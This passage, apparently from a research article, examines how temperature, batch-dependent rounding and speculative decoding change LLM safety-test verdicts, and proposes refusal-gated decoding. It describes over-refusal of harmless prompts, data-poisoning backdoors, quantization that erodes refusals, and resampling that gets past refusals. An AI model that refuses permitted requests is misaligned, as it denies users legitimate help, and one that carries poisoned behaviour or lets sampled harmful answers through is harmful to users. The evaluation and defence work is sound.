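Larsen's most reassuring figure is for single runs at temperature zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the Llama judge, Larsen calculated how often the label of one response, or the majority label of three, matched the majority label of all five responses at the same temperature.

| Temperature | One response | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
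| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Based on these figures, Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The test is lenient because the single response is one of the five that decide the majority. If a coin toss decided each response's label, a single response would still match the majority about 69% of the time.

The 98.7% means that repeating the greedy test will give nearly the same result. It does not show that the result would hold under sampling, or that the model is safe, since a model that complied with every request would score 100%. A prompt that the model refuses with probability 0.9 also looks perfectly reliable at temperature zero, although one sampled response in ten is unsafe. The prompt with "Sure" at 0.40 looks just as reliable, although its greedy response is always unsafe and most of its samples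 are refusals.

Drawing more samples does not solve this if the tester looks only for the majority label. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in five, the majority label is "refusal", and more samples only make the tester more certain of it. For a product with many users, the rate of harmful answers matters more than the majority label.

Larsen also recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical products because the model's behaviour is most stable there. Stability helps a developer find a failure and confirm that a fix works, but it makes harmful greedy responses as repeatable as safe ones. The flip rate and the stability index can't show whether a lower temperature makes a product safer on balance.

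Larsen does not report the surviving share. Calculating it requires the labels of the responses at T = 1 and at temperature zero, matched by prompt. Larsen's paper links to a public repository of code and data, and if that includes the individual labels, the share is simple to calculate.

Larsen reports that for 454 combinations of a prompt and a model, at least one of the 20 responses was fully compliant. For the median combination, an attacker would need two attempts on average to get the first full answer. In at least half of these combinations, then, the model fully complied in at least half of its responses, and these combinations must account for at least half of all the fully compliant responses. This is only a hint that a substantial share of full compliance survives at temperature zero, since the 20 responses include the five at that temperature, and a model that complies half the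 time under sampling can still refuse under greedy decoding.

### Averages that hide changed verdicts

Earlier work had suggested that using greedy decoding instead of sampling hardly affects safety test results. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compiled 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics and measured the share that each model fulfilled. They normally sampled at a temperature of 0.7, but reran six models with greedy decoding as a check.

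| Model | Fulfilled at T = 0.7 | Fulfilled at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Xie and colleagues concluded that greedy decoding had no significant effect on refusals. This is about right for the average. Only Vicuna's difference is as large as five points, and elsewhere in the paper its rate at temperature 0.7 is 0.35, which would reduce the difference to two points.

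However, the table shows little about individual requests. For Llama 3 8B, the rates correspond to about 97 and 101 fulfilled requests. Four refusals may have turned into full answers with no other changes, or 40 refusals may have turned into answers and 36 answers into refusals. The change in the average depends only on the difference between the numbers of changes in each direction, while the flip rate depends on their sum.

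Xie and colleagues also ran 26 open models three times each at T = 0.7 and found that the fulfilment rates varied little. This doesn't rule out frequent flips either, because random changes on different prompts mostly cancel in the overall rate. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of fulfilling each of 100 requests and always refuses the other 340. About 50 verdicts (11%) would change between any two runs, but the overall rate would typically differ by only one or two percentage points.

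The same thing can happen when the temperature changes. In the earlier invented set of 100 prompts, 20 prompts have a failure probability of 0.8 under sampling and the other 80 have one of 0.05. The expected failure rate is 20% under both greedy decoding and sampling. The flip rate is zero under greedy decoding, but under sampling it is 14% with two responses per prompt, 32% with five and 71% with twenty.

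Prasad and Pal found the same combination on a larger scale, with a flip rate of up to 53% at T = 1 while average attack success changed only modestly. They ran each of nine models from six families at three levels of numerical precision and six temperatures, which gave about 322,000 responses. Six models jointly judged the responses. Prasad and Pal recommend that anyone making safety claims about a model at a high temperature report how stable its verdicts are over several samples, as well as the average. At such a high flip rate, a developer who tries to fix the particular prompts that failed in one run could find that the list of failures is considerably different in another.

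The average does not always stay the same. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, after fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. The examples were harmless, but training on such examples is known to weaken refusals. For each model and each of two datasets, they trained five versions that differed only in the random seed, then tested them on the 440 requests from *SORRY-Bench* at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

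The Llama-based models were always more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. The Llama increase can't be explained by repeated attempts, which explained much of the 2023 jailbreak result, because this comparison is between single responses. Sampling must have added more risk on prompts with safe greedy responses than it removed on prompts with unsafe ones.

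The effect was small compared with the differences between versions. In the most extreme case, at T = 0.7, one version of the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%, although both were trained on the same data. The ranges at the two temperatures overlapped considerably, and Fraser and colleagues warn that a researcher who had trained only one version might have reached a different conclusion. But they tested the same versions at both temperatures, so the overlap is less of a problem than it looks. How much each version changed is more informative, and a consistent change can be real even when the versions differ widely.

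In one of their examples of a flip, a user asks for the meanest possible message about Chinese and Asian students. At T = 0.7, a fine-tuned Llama model scolds the user and refuses on one run, but on another it writes a racist message that calls the students enemies and a danger to the nation.

### Behaviour that training puts there

Flips are most common where a model is close to evenly split between refusing and complying. An attacker who can influence a model's training may be able to make the unwanted behaviour much more robust than it is in these borderline cases.

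In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to insert a chosen item, such as the year 1997 or the name Guatemala, into its answers to one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. In other versions, the item could be anything from a category, such as any country in Central America. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if the item appeared in the response. An unwanted country name in a poem is harmless, but the same method could be used to promote a product or a political cause.

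For three of the models, Sun and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 0.7, using 16 versions of the attack. The average success rate was 38.4% under greedy decoding and 38.9% under sampling, so about 99% of the rate remained at temperature zero. For a given model and version, the two rates differed by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The ranking by success rate was also nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.991.

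Temperature has so little effect because it only rescales the model's logits, while training changes them. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, it complies only when the decoder picks an unlikely token, and greedy decoding prevents that. Poisoned training raises the logits of the tokens that lead to the unwanted behaviour. Greedy decoding picks these tokens every time if they become the top-ranked ones, but never if they still rank second. In this experiment, the resulting increases and decreases in unwanted behaviour almost exactly cancelled.

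The attacks that used a whole category are a more demanding test of this explanation. Models trained on poisoned examples with seven different years used 39 different years on average. Spreading the probability over that many years could leave each one with too little for greedy decoding to choose it, just as greedy decoding can miss a refusal that has many wordings. Yet the success rate of the strongest category attacks fell only from 51.0% to 50.3%, probably because the important choice comes earlier in the sentence. Once the model has written "in the summer of", almost any continuation will be a year.

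Sun and colleagues compared rates for each model and version of the attack, not for each prompt, so greedy decoding and sampling may not have succeeded on the same prompts. Two very different cases would give similar averages. If the models always inserted the item on about 38% of prompts and never on the rest, the surviving share would be close to 100%. If every prompt had a 39% chance of producing the item under sampling, and the item appeared in 38% of the greedy responses, the surviving share would be 38%. Sun and colleagues also used top-k and top-p cut-offs when sampling, so their comparison can't show what happens at high temperatures without them.

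Compression can also change a model's logits and unintentionally make it less safe. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested models that save memory by storing their intermediate results, known as the KV cache, at lower precision. At low enough precision, some models stopped refusing many requests they had previously refused. The main experiments used greedy decoding, but a check on four models repeated the test at T = 0.6 with three random seeds, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. The share of lost refusals stayed within five percentage points of the greedy figure in all 12 runs. The largest change was an improvement of 4.66 points on Gemma 2 9B.

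Compression does not always have this effect. Prasad and Pal compressed model weights to four bits instead of compressing the cache, and attack success stayed the same or fell for seven of nine models. In SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Combining compression with a higher temperature was usually no worse than the sum of their separate effects.

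The KV-cache comparison also compares averages, but when failure rates are very high, averages are enough to show that mostly the same prompts fail under greedy decoding and sampling. Let g be the greedy failure rate and s the single-sample rate. Prompts with safe greedy responses make up 1 − g of the total, so they can contribute at most 1 − g to the sampled rate. The surviving share, meaning the fraction of unsafe samples that fall on prompts that also fail at temperature zero, is therefore at least (g + s − 1)/s. If both rates are 90%, this share is at least 89%. If both are 38%, as in the poisoning experiment, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison is needed.

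## Why answers still vary at temperature zero

The judge's inconsistency explained only part of the flips that Larsen found under greedy decoding, because the texts themselves often differed between runs. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so that variation must come from the calculation of the logits.

Horace He traced the cause in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each step, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1230 first, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240. A language model's logits come from very long sums,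 so adding in a different order can change them slightly.

The reason the order changes between two identical requests is less obvious. Horace He argues that the operations language models use to generate text don't depend on which graphics processor (GPU) cores finish first, so the common explanation that GPUs add up results in whatever order their cores finish is mostly wrong. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time.

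A server processes requests together in batches to save time, and the same request can be processed in batches of different sizes. The GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on the batch size. With a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits one request's sum among several cores and combines the subtotals at the end. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

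Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The server would produce the same output if it received the same requests grouped in the same way. But a user who sends one prompt twice will usually share the server with different people each time. Their requests affect the answer only by changing the order in which the kernels add numbers.

### A near-tie with numbers

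These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token ranks first. They matter when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) points out that logits between 16 and 32 can then only take values 0.125 apart.

On the earlier prompt, "Sure" had a probability of 0.40 and the refusal opening "I" had 0.35, which is almost exactly one such step from a tie. The table shows invented logits that fit those probabilities, and what happens if a different batch size moves each of the top two logits by one step.

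| First token | Logit, quiet server | Probability at T = 1 | Logit, busy server | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 20.125 | 0.40 | 20.000 | 0.35 |
| "I" | 20.000 | 0.35 | 20.125 | 0.40 |
| "Sorry" | 19.625 | 0.24 | 19.625 | 0.24 |

The chance of compliance falls from 40% to 35% under sampling, a change that a tester would need thousands of responses to measure reliably, but it falls from 100% to zero under greedy decoding. Temperature zero removes the decoder's randomness, but for a prompt this close to a tie, a negligible rounding error switches the response from compliance to refusal.

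Once two responses differ by one token, the model is continuing different texts, so the responses usually drift further apart. Khan and R tested Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, on 150 maths and science prompts, with responses of up to 128 tokens. Processing the prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time changed 69% of the responses. When they repeated 60 of the prompts one at a time, all 60 responses were identical to the originals, so random hardware variation did not cause the changes.

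Where two responses first split, the median gap between the top two logits was 0.125 and the largest was 0.375. These figures include tests of two other ways of processing the prompts. Over all tokens, the median gap was 3.12, which makes the top token more than 20 times as likely as the second, so rounding doesn't change the typical token choice. But about 8% of choices had a gap of 0.25 or less, so a response of this length contains around ten places where it could split. Longer responses contain more. When the model used a speed-up technique called speculative decoding, 32% of responses had changed by token 64 and 60% by token 128.

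Testers have no special reason to treat the response to a prompt processed alone as the true greedy response and other responses as errors. Khan and R compared four ways of doing the same calculation with a version in a more precise number format. Processing one token at a time picked a different top token from the precise version at 34 of 5,380 positions, while the other three methods did so at 24 to 29.

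### One thousand identical requests

Horace He's main experiment used a much larger model, Qwen3 235B. He sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ran as far as the physicist's date of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. Those eight responses can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so most of the versions must have split later.

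The 992 to 8 split reflects how often the server's load produced one rounding or the other, not the two tokens' probabilities. If the tokens were nearly tied, as the split suggests, sampling at T = 1 would choose each about equally often. Repeating a greedy test can therefore reveal that a prompt is near a tie, but it can't measure the failure probability p under sampling.

He then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. For matrix multiplication, this meant using one configuration for every batch, which was about 20% slower than the standard library. For attention, the step in which the model refers back to earlier tokens, it meant splitting those tokens into pieces of a fixed size. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of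 250 or into another number of pieces, depending on the load, while the batch-invariant kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

In a separate speed test, the smaller Qwen3 8B wrote 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 with a batch-invariant version that had a faster attention kernel. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much work into speed, but even the faster version would add a lot to an already large GPU bill. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs repeatable output can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. The paper suggests that this may be why companies mostly used deterministic processing for debugging and verification.

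The slowdown from making answers repeatable has since shrunk, at least in research systems. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The paper's own system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast kernels but stops the software from switching between them when the batch changes. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch fixed, with an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9% on two models.

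### How often the verdict changes

A different phrase for a birthplace is harmless, and so are most other changes in wording. Several studies have compared how often the text changes and how often the answer changes. Xin and colleagues gave two fairly large models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, repeated greedy refusal tests on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Khan and R compared the options their model chose on multiple-choice science questions.

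| Test | Responses whose text changed | Answers or verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Llama 3.1 70B (Xin and colleagues) | 37% | 1.2% |
| Maths, Qwen3 30B (Xin and colleagues) | 60% | 2.5% |
| Refusals, four models (Zhang and colleagues) | 42% to 88% | 1.0% to 4.3% |
| Multiple choice, batches of four (Khan and R) | 83% | 0 of 56 checked |

The averages changed even less. Llama's maths score stayed between 94.6% and 94.9% at all three loads, because some answers became wrong while others became right. In the refusal tests, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests varied by one to six percentage points across repeated runs.

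Some of the changed refusal verdicts may come from the judge, a commercial model that Zhang and colleagues ran at temperature zero. Like the models they assess, such judges can give different answers to the same input at that setting. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured flip rates at temperature zero of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) is the most direct study of safety. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts at temperature zero under different batch conditions, with batch sizes from 1 to 32. Some prompts, such as harmful requests and questions designed to expose bias, tested safety, and others tested knowledge and reasoning. Without the knowledge and reasoning prompts for comparison, a changed refusal might only show that the model's answers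 are unstable in general.

Automated scoring found that the safety label changed in 0.51% of rows and the capability label in 0.14%, where a row is one prompt compared across conditions. When Kadadekar read 63 of the flagged rows, only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scoring rules missed. The corrected safety rate was about 0.16%, or one row in 600, close to the uncorrected rate for capability. The gap between the uncorrected rates is therefore weak evidence that batching especially affects refusals.

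A larger study of 15 models also found no general tendency for safety labels to change more than capability labels. The rate for safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The type of safety training didn't explain the differences, though with 15 models only a strong effect would have shown up. How often a model's text changed predicted its rate of safety label changes much better, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable, because a label can't really change unless the text does. Still, comparing texts takes little compute and requires no judge, so a developer can use it to decide which models need a closer look.

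To test whether batch-dependent rounding caused the flips, Kadadekar reran 55 rows that the scoring had flagged, on one server, with and without batch-invariant kernels. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed. With the batch-invariant kernels, no labels or texts changed. The 22 out of 55 is not a typical flip rate, because the rows were chosen for having already looked unstable. The drop to zero is good evidence that the rounding caused these flips, at least in this version of vLLM on this type of GPU.

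### Safer or less safe?

The evidence conflicts on whether batch effects make answers more or less safe. Across the 15 models, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so changing the batch made the models slightly safer on balance. A separate study tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the answer, and 28 of its 31 flips were towards unsafe answers.

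Rounding errors should not favour either side, so there should be roughly as many flips in one direction as in the other. Both results are too lopsided to be chance if the flips are independent, but they may well not be. The same prompt went through several batch conditions, so a single near-tie could have produced several flips in the same direction, and a few such prompts would be enough to skew the total.

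The study with 28 unsafe flips found no overall effect of neighbouring requests on safety. But it could only have detected a change of at least about 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22% of cases that requests had shared a batch. A small effect is therefore still possible, but the study gives developers no reason to separate harmful-looking requests from the rest.

The corrected rate of 0.16% is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on one person's reading of 63 rows. The 15-model study used automated scoring without the same manual check. Most of the models were small, and Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models or ones spread over many GPUs. The maths results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama suggest that size alone doesn't prevent changed answers, but they are weak evidence about refusals.

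### Speculative decoding

Servers can also change the order of calculation within a single request. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. At temperature zero, the main model keeps a predicted token only if it also ranks that token highest. At the first mismatch, it substitutes its own top-ranked token, and the draft model continues from there. In exact arithmetic, the result matches the main model's ordinary greedy output, however inaccurate the predictions are.

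Speculative decoding raises two safety concerns. Checking several tokens at once changes the rounding, just as a larger batch does, and a faulty implementation might let some of the draft model's behaviour into the output. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested both with small Llama and Qwen models.

In Kadadekar's main test, 90.7% of 2,859 responses were byte-for-byte the same with and without speculative decoding. Of the 267 that differed, ten received a different safety label, or 0.35% of all responses. The share of texts that changed, 9.3%, was well below the 60% in Khan and R's test of speculative decoding, probably partly because of the number format. Kadadekar used 16-bit numbers with 11 significant binary digits instead of the eight in bfloat16, so the steps between neighbouring logit values were an eighth of the size and fewer tokens were nearly tied.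 When Kadadekar switched to bfloat16, many more texts changed, but no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 percentage points.

To test whether a draft model's behaviour can leak into the main model's responses, Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused only 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% before training. When it was used as the draft for an unchanged main model, all 4,006 responses were identical to those produced with the ordinary draft. A harmful guess can only slow generation, because the main model rejects it unless it would have written the same thing anyway.

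This is reassuring about one version of vLLM at temperature zero, but it doesn't extend to sampling, where some servers accept the draft model's guess if it is plausible enough and that model could have more influence. The tests could also miss changes of less than about 7 or 8 percentage points in the overall safety rate for a single pair of models. Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter model, but only with speculative decoding, so that run can't show whether the technique made a difference.

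### From the laboratory to a live server

If a developer runs the same model at temperature zero in both testing and the product, the average failure rate measured in testing should carry over well. It can't change by more than the share of verdicts that flip, even if every flip goes in the same direction. With 1,000 test prompts, the corrected flip rate of 0.16% means one or two changed verdicts, and the rate for the most fragile of the 15 models means about 24. By comparison, Larsen found mixed verdicts on nearly one prompt in five over five responses at T = 1.

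A prompt's verdict stays the same across server loads if the model's top choice is clear, but it may change if the top choices are nearly tied. Such a prompt then has no single greedy response, so it may count as a systematic failure when the server is quiet and a sampling-dependent one when it is busy. Retrying an identical request at temperature zero can therefore occasionally help an attacker, but only on the few prompts whose verdict depends on load.

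Kadadekar advises testing refusals with the batch settings and kernels that the product will use. A developer could also use batch-invariant kernels in both the test and the product, as long as the hardware and software match. Otherwise, running the greedy test several times under different loads will find many of the unstable prompts. A developer with access to the logits may need only one run. In Khan and R's data, the gap between the top two tokens almost perfectly separated the positions that rounding could flip from the rest. A narrow gap matters most in the first few tokens, because they usually determine whether the model refuses or complies.

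*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) lists several sources of variation that someone testing another company's service can't see. These include batch size and differences between the machines that handle each request. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, other people's requests can also affect which sub-networks are used.

Faults in the service can affect answers more than rounding does. InfoQ (2025) reported on three overlapping bugs at Anthropic in August and September 2025. One was a compiler error in the step that finds the most probable tokens, and it affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A laboratory test of the same model on other hardware would not have revealed the error.

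Where a company has removed the temperature setting, a tester can't run a greedy test and may get no warning. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, says it ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7, so a tester who asks for temperature zero there gets sampled responses. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) left GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro out of its comparison at temperature zero because neither had a temperature control. Without that control, a tester has to draw several responses to each prompt and estimate p directly.

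## Requests refused at temperature zero but answered when sampled

Server load changes few verdicts at temperature zero, but sampling changes many more, because a model can answer a request when sampled that it refuses under greedy decoding. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 27 billion parameters.

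The study used 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks, which label 1,300 as harmful and 1,350 as harmless. Each model answered every prompt once under greedy decoding and ten times at each of the temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2. Three small judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal. Judges label garbled text unreliably, so a separate filter identified it.

### How many refusals survive

When models refused a request at temperature zero, the response sampled at T = 1, a common default, was also a coherent refusal in 96.8% of cases on average, with a range of 94.0% to 99.7% across models and benchmarks. At T = 2, the top of the usual range, the average was 91.9%.

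The table combines the three benchmarks and covers only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. A refusal counts as lost if the sampled response was an answer or garbled text. The any-of-10 columns give the share of prompts with at least one coherent answer in ten responses, so garbled text does not count there.

| Model | Refusals lost, T = 1 | Any-of-10, T = 1 | Refusals lost, T = 2 | Any-of-10, T = 2 |
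|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.3% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.9% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.6% | 10.9% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.0% | 14.2% | 15.0% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.5% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5% | 17.2% | 9.1% | 25.1% |

The answers at T = 1 came from a minority of the refused prompts. Qwen2.5 answered only 17% of the prompts it had refused at least once in ten draws, and it answered those about a third of the time. If every refused prompt had the same 5.5% chance of an answer, about 43% would have been answered at least once. The other models show a similar pattern. Ten draws are enough to find most prompts of this kind, since a prompt with a 30% chance of an answer will be answered at least once in ten draws 97% of the time. Estimating much rarer failures would require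 extrapolation.

All seven models used cut-offs that remove unlikely tokens, and the results depend on them. With Llama's default nucleus threshold of 0.9, 99.97% of its responses at T = 2 were garbled, so Howard and colleagues gave it a cut-off that adapts to the spread of the probabilities. Qwen2.5 used a stricter threshold of 0.8, which can rule out an answer altogether. Without cut-offs, the models would probably have answered more of the requests at T = 1 that they refused at temperature zero.

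When a model refuses a request at temperature zero but not when sampled, the sampled response isn't necessarily harmful. An answer full of warnings counts as a non-refusal, and so does a reply that the request is impossible. Howard and colleagues report harmfulness for only a small part of these cases, 31 unusual prompts on which the temperature-zero response begins by offering help and then declines. At T = 2, 104 of the 310 samples on these prompts were coherent non-refusals, and the judges labelled 31 samples harmful.

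However, the judges may have missed some requests that the model refused at temperature zero but answered when sampled. Three of the paper's authors labelled 50 responses by hand, and their majority label matched the judges' on 45. The judges labelled the other five as refusals, but most of the authors did not.

Sampling can also turn a harmless answer into a harmful one. Among prompts whose greedy response was a harmless answer, 0.72% to 1.40% of samples at T = 2 were harmful, depending on the model. The rate is low partly because this group contains most of the benchmarks' harmless prompts.

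### Mistaken refusals and harmful answers

Some of the refusals that disappeared under sampling were mistakes. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding were labelled harmless. XSTest, one of the three benchmarks, is designed to detect this kind of excessive caution.

For Qwen2.5, Howard and colleagues give enough detail to separate refusals of harmful prompts from refusals of harmless ones. With greedy decoding, the model refused 1,019 harmful prompts and 88 harmless ones, 1,107 in all. Sampling at T = 1 lost 5.5% of these refusals overall, but 4.4% of the refusals of harmful prompts. By subtraction, it lost nearly a fifth of the refusals of harmless prompts, which made up 8% of all refusals but about a quarter of the losses. Sampling therefore undoes mistaken refusals more readily than justified ones, and the overall 5.5% overstates the damage to safety.

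Looking only at greedy refusals also leaves out the harmful prompts that the model answers at temperature zero. The next table covers all 1,300 harmful prompts and counts garbled responses as non-refusals.

| Model | Harmful prompts not refused, T = 0 | Harmful prompts not refused, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.3% | 19.2% |
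| Gemma 4 E2B | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% | 24.3% |

Every model's non-refusal rate at temperature zero was more than half its rate at T = 2. Of the prompts it refused at temperature zero, Gemma 4 12B still refused the largest share at T = 2, but it refused fewer harmful prompts than Qwen3.8 at both temperatures. A model can keep a large share of its refusals because it refuses only the clearest cases, so this share isn't suitable for ranking models by safety.

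The Qwen2.5 figures suggest that just under 80% of non-refusals at T = 2 survive under greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, the model refused 1,019 harmful prompts and failed to refuse 281. With one sample per prompt at T = 2, it would be expected to answer about 63 of the 1,019 and refuse about 41 of the 281. About 240 of its roughly 300 sampled answers would therefore be to prompts that it also answers under greedy decoding. Some of these answers are harmless, so the share for harmful answers alone could be higher or lower.

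At ordinary temperatures, sampling may make almost no difference on average. Howard and colleagues report how often Llama 3.1 8B refused prompts labelled harmful and answered those labelled harmless. At T = 1 it did so on 90.4%, 93.7% and 83.8% of prompts in the three benchmarks, and the greedy figures are all within 0.2 percentage points of these.

### Why the opening matters

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after safety training and found that the training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. If those tokens begin a refusal, the rest of the response usually completes it. If sampling produces a different opening, the model may not return to refusing, because safety training has less effect on later tokens.

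Refusal openings can be very uniform. Qwen2.5 refused 91 of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". In a separate experiment at T = 2, 57% of samples repeated the first four tokens of the greedy refusal, an average probability of about 0.87 per token. Many samples can therefore depart from the greedy refusal early even when each token is likely to match it.

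Most of the departures were still refusals. Of all the samples, 19% opened with another familiar refusal phrase and 24% with something else, which could still turn into a refusal. In the larger experiment, too, a higher temperature mostly changed how the model refused. On the harmful prompts Qwen2.5 had refused, the share of responses that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, but the share of coherent answers rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

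Whether a model refuses also seems to be largely settled before it generates the first token. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. Given one prompt that the model would refuse under greedy decoding and one that it would answer, the classifier could tell which was which more than 99% of the time. Even when the activations favour refusal, many openings are possible, and sampling can pick a less likely one that leads to an answer.

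A model can represent a response as harmful and still continue writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's activations separate harmful from harmless text more clearly as the response gets longer. This separation is weak at ordinary response tokens but becomes clear when the experimenters insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

Training can make refusals depend less on how the response opens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged training method had 2.7 times as large an effect as a standard one in lowering the probability of tokens 20 to 100 in unsafe responses. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to commit to a decision at the start of a response and drew 12 samples per harmful request under various decoder settings. At most 0.2% of the changed decisions in the trained models were switches to compliance.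 In some versions, 20% to 30% of samples had a different decision from the greedy response, but these switched between refusing and redirecting the user to something safe, so a high rate of changed decisions can be harmless if both decisions are acceptable.

### Checking the greedy opening first

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, a way to sample at high temperatures without losing greedy refusals. The decoder starts every response greedily and compares the text with a list of refusal openings after each token. It continues greedily as long as the text begins with a listed opening or could still become one, as "I" could become "I cannot". If the text stops matching, as with "I think", the decoder discards it and starts again from the prompt with ordinary sampling. If the text still matches when the response ends, the user gets the complete greedy refusal.

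Sampling restarts from the prompt, so the greedy tokens don't influence the sampled answer. On the requests the model answers, its responses come from the same distribution as they would without the check and are just as varied. The check is short because most answers stop looking like refusals almost immediately. It used about one to three extra tokens on answered prompts and increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3%, while generating a full greedy response first nearly doubled it. A variant that uses the classifier on the prompt's activations to skip the check in clear cases added at most 0.5% to the median response time.

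At T = 2, the method raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts answered at least once in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%. The remaining failures mostly come from refusals with unusual openings. For Qwen2.5, the check missed 20% of greedy refusals, many of which began by deflecting the request or objecting to it. On the two newer Qwen models, a few failures occurred because the greedy check opened differently from the earlier greedy response, which can happen between runs at temperature zero.

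The check also preserves mistaken refusals. Gemma 4 E4B answered 76.6% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts with plain sampling at T = 2 and 68.5% with the check. Under plain sampling, a user who retries a refused harmless request might get an answer, but with the check the model will usually refuse it every time.

The check can do little when the greedy response is itself a harmful answer. The opening of that response doesn't match a refusal, so the decoder samples as usual and may well produce another harmful answer. Llama 3.1 refused 73.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts under greedy decoding and 75.7% with the check at T = 2. The small improvement comes from samples that happened to be refusals.

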